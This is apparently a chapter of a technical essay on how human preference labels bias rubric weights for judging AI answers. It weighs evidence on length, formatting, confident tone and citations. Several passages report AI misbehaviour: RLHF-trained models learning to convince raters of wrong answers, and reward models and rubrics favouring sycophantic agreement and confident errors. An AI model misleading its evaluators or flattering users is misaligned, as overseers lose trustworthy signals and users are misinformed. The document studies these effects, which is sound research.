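Developers often use preference data to write the items as well as to weight them. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists 5 to 15 qualities on which the two answers in each pair differ. Software then merges thousands of these qualities into a rubric of about 20 items. An optional step scores the labelled pairs on each candidate item and keeps only the items on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. With this step, judges that used the rubric picked the preferred answer 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%.

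Dropping an item is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so item selection is open to the same bias as fitting. Suppose the rubric in the worked example has room for only one item. If the labels reflected the target quality alone, accuracy would be the better predictor, with a slope of 0.76 against 0.44 for thoroughness. With raters who like length and miss half of the differences in accuracy, the slope for accuracy falls to 0.41 and the slope for thoroughness rises to 0.61, so the developer would keep thoroughness. Accuracy would then be absent from the rubric, and a later reader would have no low weight to question.

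Roy and colleagues mention length and brevity as qualities that this step can remove, since either may distinguish the responses in many pairs yet match the raters' preference in only about half of them. This is useful when raters have no consistent preference about length, but if they do have one, the step will tend to keep length and any quality correlated with it.

They also caution that a rubric can predict preferences and still be easy to exploit. In one of their examples, a vague rubric leads a judge to give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. Selecting rubrics for agreement with preferences does not always make them easier to exploit. Of the six methods of writing rubrics that Roy and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted preferences was also the hardest to exploit.

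### What happens to an item pushed below zero

If g·d is negative and larger in magnitude than b, the fitted weight falls below zero. We can add a conciseness item to the worked example, which the owner and the raters both weight at 0.1. The item is uncorrelated with accuracy and correlates −0.5 with thoroughness and −0.8 with length.

| | Accuracy | Thoroughness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
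| Weights the owner wants | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fit without a constraint | 0.68 | 0.41 | −0.16 |
| Fit with weights of zero or more | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the rubric would penalize concise answers. Liang and colleagues prevent this by requiring every weight to be zero or more, but the labels still reflect the raters' preference for length. Because conciseness can no longer take a negative weight, the fit partly compensates by raising the weight on thoroughness from 0.41 to 0.50, further from the 0.30 the owner wanted.

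The constraint also removes a warning that the labels may be biased. A negative weight on something the owner values is an obvious reason to check the labels again, but a zero is easier to overlook because it has more explanations that don't involve biased labels.

### Why more labels do not help

Extra labels reduce random error in the weights but do not change g·d. Suppose the random part of the raters' preferences in the original two-item example has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the thoroughness weight would run from roughly 0.35 to 0.75. With 10,000 pairs, it would run from 0.53 to 0.57. Both intervals are centered on 0.55 and exclude the owner's 0.30.

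*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) describes a related result for researchers who use language models to annotate data, such as television advertisements, and then correct the results with a small set of human labels. When the human labels contain errors, the correction moves the estimates towards what those labels would give, which differs from the true value, and adding more human labels does not close the gap. The size of the gap follows a different formula there because the errors are random errors in a predictor.

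Selecting labels more strictly has the same limit. Liang and colleagues fitted their weights only to pairs on which all raters agreed. This should remove many careless choices, but it cannot remove a preference that all the raters share.

Labels from other people can reduce the bias if their tastes differ, because the fit depends on the average value of g across the labels. If half of the labels came from raters who were indifferent to length, the bias in the thoroughness weight would fall from 0.25 to 0.125.

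## What human preference labels reward and what they miss

The bias formula contains g, the weight that raters themselves give to a nuisance feature. Ordinary preference data do not measure g directly, because long or neatly formatted answers usually differ from short or plain ones in other ways too. A counterfactual pair removes most of those other differences by using two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature.

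### Pairs made by rewriting twice

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built counterfactual pairs for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness.

GPT-4o answers a question, then rewrites the answer to add the feature, for instance with the instruction to make it longer but change nothing else. It then rewrites this new version to remove the feature. Raters compare the two rewrites and never see the original. Rewriting also tends to change wording and tone, which would influence anyone comparing an original with a rewrite. When both versions are rewrites, these side effects should roughly cancel.

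Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures. Skew is the share of pairs on which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share on which a model disagrees with the majority of human raters. Suppose people choose the jargon-heavy version in 20 pairs out of 100, and a model chooses it in 20 different pairs. Both have a skew of 20%, but the model's miscalibration is 40%.

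Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a screening test for AI tasks judged four of the features. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language-processing research, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those answers themselves. The table compares the human majority with the average of four reward models on the three features with the clearest figures.

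| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | about 90% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People liked lists as much as the reward models did, but they usually rejected padding and jargon. They split about evenly on sycophancy, whereas LLM judges chose the more flattering version 75% to 85% of the time. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across all five features.

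These samples are small. After Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and split votes, 89 length pairs remained, so the 33.7% has a margin of error of about ten points. The published prompt for removing structure duplicates the one for removing flattery. This is probably an error in the appendix, since people are unlikely to have chosen one version nine times out of ten if both had kept their lists.

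### Raters compared with the models trained on their labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the five features in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The labels in the training data favour jargon slightly, but people who see jargon in isolation reject it about four times out of five. Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature in the counterfactual pairs correlated −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn faint regularities in their training data into strong preferences. If so, people are less biased than the models trained on their labels, and finding a bias in a reward model is weak evidence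 that the raters share it.

This is good evidence that reward models do more than copy human tastes. Random error in the human votes could shrink a correlation towards zero but not turn a positive one negative. The average hides one large exception, which is structure. Its correlation with human preference was clearly positive, and higher on the counterfactual pairs than in the training data.

The comparison also involves different people. The crowd workers were told to attend closely to content and formatting, had to justify each choice in writing, and were paid for about four minutes per pair. Many preference labels come from people under no such obligation. Some of the Skywork labels may not come from people, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human. The collection includes datasets such as OffsetBias and WildGuard, which rely heavily on language models.

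Developers fit rubric weights to ordinary pairs of answers, where a feature can predict the labels even if raters dislike it. For example, knowledgeable writers use more technical terms, so if the rubric measures knowledge poorly, an item that detects jargon can gain undue weight even if raters label carefully.

### Length

People who vote on answers to their own questions tend to choose the longer one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a public website of the same name, where users compared two anonymous AI systems with web search. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that included the difference in length between the answers. The length coefficient was 0.334, so between otherwise evenly matched answers, one that is longer by one unit of the normalized difference has a 58% chance of winning. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was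 only 0.156, which gives a 54% chance.

*SciArena* (2025) repeated the analysis on a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. Its length coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.25 for the general-purpose Chatbot Arena. This suggests that experts care less about length, although the platforms' questions also differed. Length can still matter to experts. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which also covers research questions, a difference in length was associated with a 21.4% change in the human win rate, while a measure of differences in content had no significant effect. That measure may have been too crude to capture the content raters cared about.

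These results are compatible with the counterfactual pairs, where people chose the longer version only a third of the time. GPT-4o had to lengthen those answers without adding content, so the extra words were mostly padding. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer often has more content, and voters may be using length as a sign of completeness. The observed coefficient of 0.334 is therefore a poor estimate of g, which may well be negative for pure padding.

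### Headings, lists and bold type

The evidence for formatting is more consistent, since people favour it in ordinary data and in controlled pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined seven preference datasets without choosing features in advance. For each pair of answers, the researchers converted both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network broke these differences down into 32 recurring features per dataset, and a language model described each feature in words. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

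On LMArena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often. About 45% of the pairs differed in this way, so a developer who fits weights to LMArena votes has plenty of data to learn the preference from. A simpler fit in *Dataset Featurization* (2025) suggests a similar preference in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled by crowd workers, where having clear, distinct sections received one of the largest positive weights.

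Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small test with much weaker results. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in Markdown (a simple code for headings, lists and bold type) and the other written as plain prose. They chose the Markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts and agreed on barely half of the pairs. Soumik discarded a second volunteer's verdicts because that volunteer had picked the first answer every time. Four of the five LLM judges chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

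With so few verdicts, the human figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 69%. That range includes both 50%, which would mean no preference, and the 65.5% in the Skywork data. It falls well below the 90% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but majority voting explains part of the gap. If each rater independently picks the structured version four times out of five, the majority of three will pick it about nine times out of ten. GPT-4o may also have improved an answer's organisation when told to make it more structured. Soumik's pairs differed only in formatting, so they probably come closer to measuring a preference for formatting itself.

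### Headings and expert judgments of content

In a study of machine-written literature surveys by Guo and colleagues, specialists compared two surveys on the same topic and gave separate verdicts on the outline, the content and the references. The verdicts on content matched those on outline 69.4% of the time, but matched those on references only 55.6%. This difference led Guo and colleagues to suspect that section titles and headings influenced how the specialists judged the content.

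The percentages alone don't establish this, because a system that plans a good outline may also write better content, and honest verdicts on the two would then agree. The workload makes the suspicion more credible. The 22 specialists outside computer science made 1,100 comparisons, and Guo and colleagues report that their whole study took about 14 hours. That leaves an average of at most 46 seconds to read two texts, often thousands of words long, and give three verdicts. Nobody can read that much in 46 seconds, so the experts must have relied largely on what they could see at a glance.

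If this is right, experts who work fast can produce labels as superficial as anyone else's. A developer who fitted weights to these verdicts would overweight the outline items, and would be less likely to suspect the error because the verdicts came from experts.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters perceived fewer factual errors in more assertive answers. More recent evidence on preferences is mixed. Holding length constant, Movva and colleagues found several features related to confidence.

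| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |

The pattern may depend on the topic. Reddit users who ask for advice seem to want a straight answer, while participants in PRISM, who discussed questions of values, preferred a model that did not take sides. The large 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF is hard to interpret because the feature combines admitting doubt, which may make an answer more honest than its rival, with dodging the question, which usually makes it worse. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where false confidence would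 be easiest to spot.

Other studies measure whether people rely on an answer, which is related to preference but not the same. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual speakers difficult geography questions. Participants saw only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to trust the model or look up the answer. In all five languages studied, they relied on strongly worded replies often enough to risk accepting many wrong ones. The risk exists because models use strong wording too freely. When GPT-4o expressed near-certainty on a multiple-choice test, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

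Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on plain statements with no marker of confidence than on emphatic ones. A rubric item that penalizes words like "definitely" would therefore miss most of the problem.

Hedging can also make people less likely to accept a correct answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged whenever it estimated that its uncertainty was high. People's acceptance of correct statements that it hedged unnecessarily fell from 87% to 49%. There were only 13 such statements, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

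If raters treat hedges in the same way when they compare answers, the labels will penalize a model for admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified. This is plausible, but none of these reliance studies collected preference labels. The evidence that labels reward a confident tone is weaker than the evidence that they reward formatting, and the direction of the effect varies between datasets.

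### Citations and unsupported claims

Citations are a good test of whether raters check an answer's claims, because raters can see that a citation is there but have to open the source to learn whether it supports the claim.

In Search Arena, users favoured answers with more citations (a coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each cited web page with the claim it was meant to support. Users favoured answers with more irrelevant citations (0.273) almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones (0.285). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. It seems that ordinary users reward the presence of a citation and rarely read the source.

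Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational, so users may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. The classification also depends on a language model. Still, if most users checked the sources, we would expect contradicting citations to count heavily against an answer.

In the literature-review contest in *OmniScientist* (2025), answers with more citations scored higher even when they discussed each reference only briefly, and selective answers that cited a few important works often lost. In one example, the number of citations almost decided the vote.

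Raters of scientific answers in SciArena preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations and cared less about the number of citations than Search Arena users did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reports that human judges of such answers preferred fewer but more diverse citations. They also marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list, which can happen when a model invents a source.

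Expertise probably explains some of this difference, since a researcher may recognise a cited paper without opening it. Effort may also explain some of it, since a rater can spot a mismatch between the text and the reference list without leaving the page. The penalty for mismatches therefore does not show that these raters also checked whether real sources supported the claims in the answer.

Human preference labels can be both contaminated and deficient in how they treat citations. If a rubric has one item for the number of sources and another for whether the sources support the claims, fitting it to labels like those from Search Arena would give the first item too much weight and the second too little.

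### Wrong answers that raters approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly measured the errors people miss. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model or another stand-in for human judgment. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a computer program or an answer to a question about a long passage was correct, then compared their verdicts with the known solution.

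Training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programs. This is the most worrying result about deficient labels for anyone who plans to use a rubric total as a reward, because training favours the kinds of errors that raters already miss in ordinary answers.

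The models tested date from 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks of this difficulty, though a mistake in a longer, more polished answer may be harder to find. The participants were also explicitly asked to judge correctness. Someone who only picks the better of two answers has less reason to look for errors, so preference labels may miss more of them than these figures suggest.

### Why errors go unnoticed

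Human preference labels miss some errors partly because raters do not read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, so that 300 crowd workers had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The workers skipped the later parts of answers more often than the earlier parts, so an error near the end is less likely to affect the label than the same error in the first sentence.

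These answers averaged about 136 words, while replies to requests for analysis in Search Arena averaged 393. If raters skip the end of a short answer, they probably skip more of a long one, which would make labels most deficient for the detailed answers that most need checking.

A rater may read a strange claim and still not penalize it. In one of de Langis and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to flavour beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other says that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. According to the mouse record, a rater lingered over the mayonnaise claim and then chose the answer that contained it. The rater may have found it funny, but the label records only a preference for that answer, and it would count like any other label in a fit.

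Checking facts also takes more time than most labelling jobs allow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers who compared answers to 50 questions. They needed 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model. De Langis and colleagues paid their crowd workers $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which is 12 minutes' pay at the $15 an hour that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid.

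Even with more time, people are not fully consistent. Feng and colleagues found that human verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent for about a third of pairs. Much of this inconsistency may be random, and if so, it distorts the weights less than errors that nearly every rater overlooks.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests that better pay may not improve labels much. In the study, people corrected labels that an AI system had already assigned. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they let fewer of its errors pass. The label a wrong answer receives may therefore depend on who reviews it.

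Giving raters an AI assistant helps, but it can introduce a new contaminant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking facts in AI-written text, a task they describe as already difficult for humans. An AI fact-checking assistant made the raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. If raters follow an AI verdict and a similar model later scores the rubric's accuracy item, the item and the label will share mistakes.

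## When a preference for length, format or confidence counts as contamination

A preference for long answers contaminates the labels only if length isn't part of the quality the score is meant to measure, and we can't tell from the labels whether it is. Whether any influence on a score is a fault depends on what the score is for, which someone has to decide first. Gottfredson regards the choice between performance measures as ultimately a matter of economic judgment and social values.

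Two public leaderboards that rank models by users' choices between answers made this decision differently. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the Chatbot Arena ranking changed after an adjustment for length and Markdown. The Arena team presented the adjustment as a way to see style and content separately. It did not regard the effect of style as an error, because for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* calls length, Markdown and loading time "confounding factors" and adjusts for all three. Whether to adjust for loading time depends on the purpose of the rating. A slow answer is worse for the person waiting, so speed belongs in a rating of the product but not in a rating of the text.

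### Three possible targets

The target could be what users prefer. The answers are for them, and they know better than an outsider whether headings help them or a short reply leaves them unsatisfied. A developer who overrules them may only be replacing their taste with another. If user preference is the target, labels that favor longer answers reflect something users want and need no correction.

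However, a vote can go against the voter's own wishes. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the argument, describes an Arena vote for an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangle has nearly twice the area. The voter presumably wanted the cake to fit the pan, so the vote didn't serve that purpose. Surge AI chose the example to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how common such votes are.

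A label may also record no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

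The target could instead be quality as an expert would judge it. This makes the most sense in fields such as medicine or law, where people ask because they cannot judge the answer themselves. But experts also have habits, which can be hard to tell from good judgment.

Research on essay marking shows why it is hard to tell whether a preference for length is contamination. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss students, which professional raters had scored from 0 to 5. Background variables and measures of the students' English together explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. The extra 24 percentage points could reflect a bias towards long essays, or writing skill that the other measures missed.

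In a second study, 84 trainee teachers rated short and long essays that experts had scored equally. The trainees gave the short essays 3.11 on average and the long ones 2.70. Either the trainees were unfair to long essays, or the experts had scored them too generously. Fleckenstein and colleagues mostly favor the first explanation, because they find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than experts. They add that the experts had trained on timed essays, where length can be a sign of fluency, whereas a long e-mail may just ramble. An owner who wants expert judgment as the target therefore has to specify which experts and what kind of text.

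The third possible target is what users would endorse on reflection, once they knew the relevant facts. Using it would reverse the cake-pan vote without letting someone with different tastes decide, and would keep a preference for headings if users stood by it. This target is the most attractive of the three but also the hardest to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether people give the same answer at another time or when the question is reworded. These checks can remove careless labels, but a rater may consistently favour long answers without having thought about why.

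### What people say they value and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing what people in the PRISM dataset said they valued with how they rated answers. PRISM's 1,396 crowd workers first rated how important various qualities were to them in an AI's answers, such as being safe, creative, or "factual and informative". They then held a median of six conversations each. In these, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

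Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these scores using 12 features calculated from the text of each answer. Seven were meant to represent qualities from the survey, and the other five, including length, were things the survey had not asked about. They used a regression to compare answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Stands for a quality in the survey? | Change in score per standard deviation |
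|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Yes | +0.05 |

Length had the largest effect, although 5.56 points is modest when the best and worst answers in a conversation typically differed by 52.

The study does not support the conclusion that people say they want facts but reward length. Nobody asked the participants about length, so they never denied caring about it. The text features were also poor measures of the surveyed qualities. For example, Chen and colleagues used the density of numbers and names to measure factual content, but this density was almost unrelated to how factual and informative participants found an answer.

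When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' perceptions of each model, people who gave a quality high priority did reward models that were strong on it. The average coefficient was 0.93, compared with 0.08 for the text features. People therefore seem to reward the qualities they say they value, as they perceive them, and length may affect those perceptions. Participants found longer answers more "factual and informative". The survey combined those two words, so we can't tell whether length made false claims more believable or the longer answers contained more information.

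The participants' written comments are closer to a test of reflection. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when they scored answers in their other conversations. The fitted slope implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length about 6.2 points less weight than someone who never asked, which is enough to cancel the average effect of length. The difference was 3.5 points when only earlier conversations were counted. These figures are rough because the software that searched the comments missed about four requests in five.

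Much of the preference for length in PRISM is probably not contamination under the reflective target. More people asked for detail than for brevity, and their scores were consistent with their requests. But the median answer had only 57 words, so wanting longer answers is weak evidence about whether people would endorse a preference for 800 words over 400.

Users also differ in their preference for length, which the average doesn't show. The weight on length, measured in units of each person's own spread of scores, had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights are roughly normally distributed, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. Six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weight reliably, so an owner who adopts users' preferences as the target still has to decide whether to follow the majority.

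The study cannot settle the matter for the expert target, because Chen and colleagues had no independent check of whether the answers were correct.

### Why longer answers can score higher without a bonus for length

A tendency for longer answers to score higher isn't enough to show that the scorer rewards length. Lin's exam study illustrates this. Three of the six sets of exam answers came from GPT-5.6 Luna and averaged about 230 characters per answer. The other three came from Claude Sonnet 5 and were 2.3 times as long. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, but the short-answer sets averaged 0.868 of full marks and the long-answer sets 0.875.

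An invented exam with three questions shows how both findings can be true.

| Question | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| First short question | 60 characters, scores 0.50 | 110 characters, scores 1.00 |
| Second short question | 120 characters, scores 1.00 | 90 characters, scores 0.50 |
| Essay | 500 characters, scores 0.85 | 1,300 characters, scores 0.85 |
| Average | 227 characters, scores 0.78 | 500 characters, scores 0.78 |

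On each short question, the longer answer wins because it makes both required points and the other makes only one. The wordy writer produces more than twice as much text overall, mostly in the essay, and gains nothing from it. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Lin gives the same kind of explanation, that length is a sign of completeness within a question but a generally wordy style is not.

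The nearly equal averages make a large bonus for length unlikely but do not rule one out. With only two model families, Lin could not separate the effect of length from other differences between the models. If Luna's answers had better content, a bonus for Sonnet's longer answers could have cancelled that advantage. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in length would be a better test.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that a simple comparison of average scores can be very misleading. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, and the comparison then suggested that a reward model disliked reviews beginning with vowels. When they rewrote each review twice, as in the counterfactual pairs for padding and jargon, the apparent effect almost disappeared. They also tried both methods on ordinary answers, and the estimated effect of length on several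 reward models was much smaller with rewriting. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons.

### Useful content, habits and padding

The result of a rewriting test depends on the instruction. A rewriter told to "make this longer but change nothing else" mostly adds padding, while one told to "add relevant details" adds content. A rubric's owner may want to reward the added content but not the padding.

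Suppose a customer asks how to return a kettle, and one reply is longer because it gives the deadline and explains where to find the shipping label. The extra length comes from useful content, so cutting it would leave the customer worse off. Raters who choose this reply are rewarding completeness, which belongs in the target under any of the three views.

Suppose that the staff who know the returns policy best also tend to write a long greeting. Removing the greeting would leave their instructions just as good. A hurried rater who takes length as a sign of care will often be right about existing replies, but will also give credit for words that did not help. Whether this is contamination depends on what the labels are meant to measure. Users may value a warm greeting for its own sake, while an expert on the returns policy would probably ignore it.

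Padding, such as repeating the deadline three times, neither helps the customer nor indicates care. In the counterfactual pairs described earlier, people chose the padded version only about a third of the time, so a developer has little reason to reward padding even if the target is users' preferences.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides quality more formally into "information mass", which grows with length, and "desirability", which does not and includes trustworthiness. Both are necessary because a measure of information alone would reward fabrication. An invented refund rule can add as much information, in the statistical sense, as a real one.

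Even a sound rubric may favour longer answers, because most items tend to check whether something is present. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of training with rubrics in which such items carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these items, but did no better on items that check for the absence of a fault. Some of the correlation between length and score may reflect useful content, and a correction that removes all of it would penalize completeness.

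In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) set a narrower target for length: extra words alone should not change the reward if two answers are equally correct. They tested this on school mathematics problems, with correct solutions that averaged either 171 or 477 words. An older reward model favoured the long solutions. Several newer ones, by contrast, were less likely to choose a correct solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was long.

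### When formatting is part of the task

Formatting belongs in the target when readers need it to use the answer. A table helps someone compare six phones on four features, and numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf who keeps looking away from the screen. The product feeds in EcomWriteBench, which have fixed displays, are another example.

Bold headings are decoration at best in a condolence message and useless in a reply that software reads aloud. A practical check is to remove the formatting and see whether readers can still find and use the information as quickly. If they can, but prefer the formatted version anyway, the preference is a matter of taste. That taste is a valid part of the criterion if the target is users' preferences, but it is contamination if the owner wants an expert's judgment of the content.

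The PRISM data offer weak evidence that some formatting is decorative. Participants rated answers with more lists and headings as more helpful and more creative. The link with helpfulness is easy to understand, but it is hard to see how a heading makes an idea more creative. A good overall impression may have raised both ratings, although the association was small and may have other causes.

### When confidence matches accuracy

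Whether a confident answer should be preferred depends on whether it is correct. Fein and colleagues propose this order, from best to worst: a direct correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models they tested violated this order by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Adding a hedge to correct answers also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

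The order alone does not determine how sure a model should be before it answers directly. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model is right with probability p. A direct answer earns 3p on average, and a hedged one earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The direct answer is better when p is above one half.

Now suppose the outcomes are worth 6, 5, 4 and 0 points, so that failing to hedge a wrong answer loses four points and hedging a correct one loses one. The direct answer then scores 6p on average and the hedged one 4 + p, so the model should be more than 80% sure before it answers directly. Both scales keep the proposed order. The first might suit a trivia game, and the second a service that gives medical advice. The rubric's owner has to choose between them, because raters' preference for confidence is contamination only where it exceeds what the chosen scale justifies.

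A preference label is poor evidence of the point where confidence matches accuracy. The two match if about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right, but a rater sees only two answers and often does not know whether either is correct. The rater has to check the facts to know whether a confident sentence deserves the top score or the bottom one.

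## What rubrics fitted to preferences have turned out to reward

Several research groups have learned whole rubrics from preference data and published the items, so we can compare the items with the tastes raters show in their labels. The most revealing example, from OpenAI, is *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examines what the company's reward models learned from large sets of human judgments. Its method, ARGO, searches for a rubric that makes an LLM judge agree with a reward model.

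1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, usually with items, descriptions and a scoring rule.
2. An LLM judge reads one candidate and uses it to compare pairs of answers that the reward model has also compared.
3. The candidate scores well if the judge's probabilities are close to the reward model's. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being better. The penalty is 0.23 if the judge says 60% and 0.55 if it says 40%.
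4. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that score well, and notes on what worked go into its next prompt.

### Ordinary users and policy experts

Sodhi and colleagues ran the search on two reward models, one trained on data from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The table compares one of the top-scoring rubrics for each model.

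| | Rubric from ordinary users | Rubric from policy experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fourth in the list, after relevance, concrete output and helpfulness | Second in the list, after giving exactly what the user requested |
| Missing information | Penalizes refusal to guess if the user invites speculation | Prefers a short refusal or one precise question to invented details |
| Tone | Rewards warm or confident language that affirms the user's view | Rewards natural language and penalizes out-of-place validation |
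| Unrequested suggestions | Rewards them where appropriate | Penalizes them if they overshadow the request |
| Length | Penalizes wordiness when a direct fix is clear | Penalizes menus of options and prefers refusals under 60 words |

Under the ordinary users' rubric, code, lists, names and steps are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" are present. According to the same rubric, the reward model scores answers higher when they accept the user's premise than when they question it. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could produce a model that confidently gives people what they ask for but makes more errors that only a close reader would notice.

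Some of these preferences are legitimate whatever the rubric is meant to measure. If someone asks for five book titles, a list of five titles is a better answer than an abstract discussion of how to choose a book. But if one of the books doesn't exist, the experts' rubric explicitly penalizes the answer, while the rubric fitted to preferences may let the list's usefulness outweigh the error.

Neither rubric rewards length for its own sake, which fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people usually reject padding when they see it in isolation. The experts' rubric lets the judge tolerate an answer in the wrong language if it reads naturally. Few owners would want that, so expert labels don't guarantee a clean rubric either.

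### How much the comparison can show

The two groups saw different questions and answers, as Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge. If the ordinary users mostly asked for code and lists while the experts mostly saw sensitive requests, the rubrics would differ even if both groups had the same tastes. Isolating the effect of the raters would require both groups to label the same pairs.

Each rubric was also fitted to labels from a reward model trained on the users' choices, and reward models can exaggerate faint regularities in their training data. The rubric may therefore give a confident tone more weight than the users did. When Sodhi and colleagues searched for rubrics with the users' raw labels instead, accuracy at the end of training was about 64%, compared with about 76% with the reward model's labels. They suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the human choices. This is plausible,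 but they do not say whether they tested both sets of rubrics against the same labels. If they used the reward model's labels for both, the rubrics fitted to them had a built-in advantage.

Even at 76% agreement, the judge disagrees with the reward model on about a quarter of pairs, so the rubric leaves much of the reward model's behaviour unexplained. Some of the rubric's phrases could also have no effect on agreement. Sodhi and colleagues do not report deleting the clause about minor inaccuracies to see whether agreement fell, a simple check on their most striking result.

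ARGO also learns whole rubrics, with no separate step for fitting weights. Partway through training, a rubric for the experts gave 30% of the weight to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy, 15% each to following instructions and conciseness, 10% to clarity, and 5% each to tone and safety. Later rubrics mostly dropped the numbers, left the judge to combine the items, and agreed better with the reward model. The order and wording of the final items suggest their importance, but we can't calculate how much accuracy would outweigh a concrete list.

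### A better-looking page with broken buttons

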